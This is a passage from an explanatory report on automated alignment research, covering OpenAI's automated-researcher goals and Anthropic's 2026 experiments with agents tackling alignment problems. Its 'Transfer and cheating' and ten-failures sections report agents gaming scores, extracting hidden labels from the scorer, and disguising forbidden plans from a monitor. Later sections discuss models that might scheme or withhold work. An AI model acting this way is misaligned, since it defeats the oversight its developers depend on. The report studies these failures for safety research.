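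The experiments used little computing power and data, and they do not establish what a model with a hidden goal would do. The argument for honesty assumes that the model is only trying to get a high reward for its confession. A model that expected people to train away its goal would have a reason to lie even if lying lowered its reward.

Because the grader does not need to know whether the model broke a rule, developers could add confessions to all reinforcement learning, not only to special safety exercises. The computing power used for this kind of alignment training would then grow with the computing power used for capabilities. Barak and colleagues think such a link may be crucial. The 20% pledge of 2023 lacked it because the pledge was for a fixed amount of computing power.

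### The automated researcher returns

On October 28, 2025, Pachocki and Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to build a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reports that Altman, asked when AGI would arrive, said the term had become overloaded and that he preferred to aim for the automated researcher.

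In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had reached the first target by its own measurements. It defined the intern as a system that people direct and that can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. The company also published figures on how its research organization was using AI agents:

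- By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, their total running time had still been below that of the human staff.
- The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. For the heaviest-using tenth, the figure was more than $7,000.
- Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they also had much more computing power.
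- From January to July, agents generally became more successful at tasks of several levels of difficulty. But over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The first figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed experiment counts as much as one that spends eight hours and finds something. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described it as more than three days of research output for every day of human work. OpenAI expected the overall pace of research to rise by less than these figures, because the tasks agents cannot do become the bottleneck.

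The figure on interventions is a better measure of the intern's independence. It covers tasks shorter than the few days in OpenAI's definition, and the company found that agents needed significant steering, especially on more complex tasks. This still fits the definition, which requires human direction. The system is far from automating at least 99% of research tasks, as Leike wanted in 2023.

OpenAI has made progress mostly in automating ordinary machine learning work, and not in automating the choice of what to work on, as Leike's team had set out to do. The company's agents write code, monitor training runs and solve technical problems so well that one internal team stopped holding sessions to help researchers with such problems. High-level planning was a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

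### One researcher for both jobs

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher, and expected its narrow scope to make it easier to align. The 2028 target is an automated researcher for AI research in general. OpenAI now presents alignment as one of its uses, writing that it "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

Work on Leike's version of the goal continues at Anthropic, which he joined in 2024. In *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that people only need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well; they do not have to align superintelligence directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an early experiment with this kind of system.

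Critics of the 2022 plan warned that an automated alignment researcher would also speed up work on capabilities. That objection is more serious now that OpenAI intends this speedup. The company is working toward recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do an increasing share of the work of building their successors. Pachocki wrote that he saw RSI as the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research, but that greatly accelerating the field was not necessarily the right choice for researchers as a group. OpenAI had passed up improvements in mathematics research because it considered RSI and automated alignment research more urgent.

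Pachocki also wants a different kind of alignment from the 2022 plan, which relied on systems with few goals of their own, whose work people would review. He distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to achieve the goal people set for it, from value alignment, whether it acts on good principles when instructions are unclear or conflict. He considers value alignment more important in the long run, and wants future AI to hold human values whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. Such values would help where no reviewer can judge the work, but they are much harder to verify than the quality of a research result.

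OpenAI admitted in its September report that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", and that progress in alignment might not keep up with capabilities. Pachocki went further, writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until laboratories shared safety standards. But he also argued that people need much smarter models soon to defend against dangerous AI. Kahn called this reasoning circular. The two positions are compatible if laboratories slow down whenever their safety evidence is inadequate, but that policy would depend heavily on who decides what is adequate.

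Pachocki wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory standards. He also wants laboratories to build safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI has since published initial guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case for an automated researcher would have to settle what would show that a system is aligned, a question Leike left open in 2022. The chain of thought, one of the main sources of evidence, is also becoming less reliable.

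OpenAI slowed some of its work in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7, it restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Leike had hoped in 2022 that such computing power would go to alignment, but OpenAI did not report how much of the work on other models was alignment research.

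## Automated alignment researchers put to the test in 2026

In 2026, the most direct tests of the plan's third part came from Anthropic rather than OpenAI. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had a team of AI agents work for five days on the open alignment problem of how to train a strong model when only a weaker one supplies the labels. Two of the five authors, Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had studied the same problem in OpenAI's Superalignment program.

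### Nine agents and one score

The weak teacher was an open language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student had 4 billion. The student had to tell which of two chatbot answers was better. As in the 2023 experiments, the score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 1 means full recovery. The agents could not see the correct labels, so they sent the student's predictions to a separate program, which returned the PGR.

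Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel and shared findings and code. Each started from a different, loosely worded research direction. In a second run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score for performance gap recovered (PGR). In early trials, the agents also did worse with a fixed workflow, because it led them to run full experiments before checking the assumption behind an idea with a small test.

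Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Of the tasks OpenAI tested in 2023, with other models and data, its student models did worst at predicting preferences.

The comparison gave the agents several advantages. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and worked for far more hours. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledged. The true figure is probably somewhat lower than 0.97, though it would have to be much lower to change the conclusion.

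One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong. It uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the opinion the student already had before training:

P(yes | teacher's label) ∝ P(teacher's label | yes) × P(yes)

Suppose the teacher answers yes. It gives this answer 70% of the time when yes is correct and 30% of the time when no is correct, and the untrained student gives yes a probability of 10% (all numbers are illustrative). The combined probability of yes is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.27), or about 21%, so the student trains on a label close to no. The method estimates the teacher's reliability separately for each example, using signals such as the teacher's confidence. It then trains the student, updates the estimates using the student's improved predictions, and repeats.

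The researchers could follow all of the agents' methods, and spent far less time understanding and verifying them than they would have needed to invent them. This partly supports Leike's 2022 claim that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. But much of the evaluation came from the score, which had already shown which methods deserved a closer look.

### Transfer and cheating

The researchers also applied two of the methods to judging math solutions and computer code, to see whether they worked on other tasks. The agents' best method worked on both. The other method relied heavily on the predictions the student made before training. It worked for math but failed for code, where those predictions were much worse.

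The researchers also tried the Bayesian method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. The larger model's untrained preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspected that they had elicited these preferences too crudely, by asking the model for a one-letter choice without letting it reason first, but had not tried anything better.

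The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In math, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was often the correct one. In code, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right, or ran the programs to see whether they worked. They trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. They also extracted hidden labels from the scoring program for the five examples they were least sure of, by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose.

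None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) then ran a broader test, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each kind, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing training methods.

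An agent had to describe each method in a short paper before it saw any results. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or answers written by the agent or any stronger model. This kept the agents from simply having the small model copy a better-behaved one. After about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark it calculated

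gap closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

and then took the geometric mean, which punishes uneven progress. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another averages 50% in the ordinary way, but only √(0.9 × 0.1) = 30% by the geometric mean.

The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the results for each failure. The researchers repeated the training on a second, larger model, and the last column shows how much larger it was.

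| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Size of second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
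| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 2× |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent new scenarios and score the worst behavior in each conversation, and the retrained models behaved better in almost every comparison. These conversations are the strongest evidence of real improvement because the researchers hadn't used them to select anything, whereas they had used the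 benchmark to choose which methods to examine further.

The retrained models improved, but they became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods still passed the study's check on general ability because it had too few test questions to reject drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues described the check as a way to rule out a collapse, not as proof that the model was as capable as before.

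A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. In 10 it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some methods involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. But the monitor and the agents both used Claude Opus 4.8, so the count would miss any cheating that model could not recognize.

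### How fair was the comparison with people?

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team then implemented and scored. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of work.

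The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it performed, so they could not fix a bad setting or drop an approach that failed. The agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and saw a score after every one. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. A few more attempts might have fixed some of these.

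Chen and colleagues accepted most of these points and did not treat the result as a direct comparison. They read it as support for a division of labor in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the GPU, which is cheap enough to make this arrangement worthwhile even if good researchers with the same feedback would do better.

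In a second, fairer test of human ideas, the team started 30 new runs from a human idea, which the agents could refine or eventually abandon, and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either, although varied starting points had helped a great deal in the weak-to-strong experiment. The agents may already have known the useful ideas, since every run began with the same kind of literature survey.

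### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In those experiments, a strong model improved much weaker ones, whereas an automated alignment researcher would have to improve models stronger than itself. In 2023, Leike expected such a researcher to start by aligning its own next version. Chen and colleagues attempted a small step in that direction by having Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training.

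The agent could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on automated tests of all ten failures. Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72%.

The result is impressive for so little data, but the agent was optimizing for the same kind of test that the researchers used to report its success. Anthropic's full training also has to prevent many problems besides these ten. The researchers did not check whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which matters because a model may go through more of it after alignment training.

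### Choosing the next experiment

An agent can make up for poor judgment by trying 150 methods, but not when each experiment takes days on thousands of chips. Leike's team had most wanted to automate the part of research that requires this judgment, which is choosing what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. The model under test describes an experiment, a second model writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the results and chooses the next experiment. The model under test has 40 hours of computing on a single GPU.

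The eight tasks come from AI research in general, such as selecting data for pretraining, though they also include modeling human preferences and training models to resist adversarial prompts. The measure is

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs / computing time the model needs

to reach the same score. A model that needs 20 hours to match what an expert achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

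The comparison with humans is fairer here than in the study of ten failures. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding model, saw their results and could revise their approach. The researchers compared the best expert attempt at each task with the model's average over six attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results had doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

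Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the submissions by originality. Most either followed an existing recipe or combined existing components, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts did not invent one either, so the benchmark gives no evidence about discovering something like a new approach to alignment. The models were also worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Those experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

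For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version in which the model could not see its score or how the program calculated it. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so hiding them might have reduced human performance just as much. The models sensibly built their own tests in almost every attempt, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly.

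### Research that nobody can score

That version still had a score, which the researchers could use afterward. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith had sorted research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a metric has improved. In normal science, they ask whether an experiment was informative or whether a hypothesis fits the data. Their answers are less exact, but new data and mathematics tend to correct mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the long-term future, people can do little but think about the question, and they have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

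Alignment research includes all three. The agents in the Anthropic experiments and the models in TasteVal worked almost entirely on the first kind.

Carlsmith was fairly hopeful about the second. He argued that people could automate empirical alignment research first, then use huge amounts of it to improve scalable oversight, tools for looking inside models, and other methods for judging the rest. He also thought that aiming for an automated researcher was at least as promising as relying on people alone, because aligning a human-level researcher is no harder than aligning a superintelligence. Anyone who could align a superintelligence without help could therefore align the researcher first and have its help with the superintelligence.

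That argument seems to imply that people can judge the researcher's work, because otherwise they could not have recognized a solution of their own. Carlsmith pointed out a gap in this reasoning, similar to one John Wentworth had raised in 2022. People who evaluate a colleague's work also know something about the colleague. A detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because few people could invent one, but a superintelligence could do so easily. Evaluators therefore need evidence about both the research and how the AI produced it. They might learn how it was produced by studying the model's behavior on problems they can check, or by examining its internals. A model scheming for power could fake the behavioral evidence, and perhaps the evidence from its internals too, or could deliberately withhold its best work.

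Companies have a strong incentive to solve part of this problem, because they also need reliable evaluation to automate fields like biology. But Carlsmith noted that a mistake in AI capabilities research usually results in a failed training run, which the company can repeat, while a mistake in the argument that a powerful system is safe might leave no one able to try again.

Experts already disagree about which alignment research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written research proposals. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only an estimated 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% after the researchers had discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgments in which they were strongly confident. It reached 77% when Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs of proposals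 with similar ratings. On the 92 remaining pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, and almost all the other models were close to chance.

These numbers fit poorly with the idea that evaluation is the easy part. In 2022, Leike cited 77% agreement between two conference committees as a reason for optimism, but here agreement reached that figure only after discussion and considerable filtering. Still, a proposal is harder to judge than finished research, because nobody has seen the results. Some of the disagreement was also trivial, as when a researcher misread a proposal, and the discussions show that people can improve their judgments with little effort.

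Models have similar trouble writing proposals. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research from the literature available in 2025 and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three benchmarks for conceptual work, covering the kind of argument used in philosophy and in thinking about AI's future.

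### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go catastrophically wrong even if the agents are not scheming. In their model of the plan, each generation of AI helps people estimate the probability that the next one is safe to use. This estimate requires what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

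One such task is deciding what an experiment implies. Nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real chance to seize control and see what it does, so researchers study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models with planted flaws. They then have to judge how well the results apply to the real system.

Adding up the evidence can also go badly wrong, even if every paper is sound. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance that a model is scheming starts at 50%, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 2¹⁰ to 1, which leaves a chance of about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same untested assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper, which leaves a chance of about 33%.

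People make both kinds of mistake without AI. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make them harder to catch, mainly because training on human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it. Copies of one model share blind spots, so their papers are less independent than papers by different people. Agents can also produce far more papers than anyone can review carefully.

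In most sciences, later results expose such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, but abandoned the idea after experiments contradicted it. In alignment, researchers might discover the error only when a misaligned system is released.

Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies, generalization and scalable oversight, both of which OpenAI proposed in 2023. Developers cannot confirm that a skill has generalized to a task people cannot check. Scalable oversight can break a hard judgment into easier ones, but experts will still disagree about some of them. Methods such as debate also rely on the parts fitting together logically, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain estimates that may all be wrong for the same reason.

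Bowkis and colleagues show that this failure is possible, but not how common it would be. They do not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by humans. They propose ways to find out, such as having one team hide errors in a body of papers while another team looks for them with AI help. This would extend the planted-flaw test that Leike wanted in 2023 from single pieces of work to whole bodies of research.

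### What the hidden labels provided

Chen and colleagues cited this argument as a reason to begin with failures that have benchmarks. The dispute is therefore about how much of alignment research resembles these problems, more than about what the agents achieved. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the hidden labels let the agents tell which ideas to keep and let the researchers confirm that the winning method worked. Nobody has such labels for whether a new model would betray its developers if it could get away with it.

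People can turn some unscored problems into scored ones by building benchmarks, and Wen and colleagues expect this work to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. However, a benchmark covers only failures that somebody has thought of. Agents could train a model to avoid every security hole in a test set, and the model could still write code with a kind of hole that the set lacks. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each measurement slow and expensive. If agents eventually design the benchmarks too, as Bowkis and colleagues expect, a flaw in one could distort all the research that relies on it.

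Wen and colleagues suggest, more ambitiously, that if agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision on problems with known answers, people could use it to train models for problems without known answers. This is the best case for the plan's third part, and it would explain why they chose this problem first. But the solution would have to keep working under new conditions, and the Bayesian method failed when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. They could tell it had failed only because they could still score the result.
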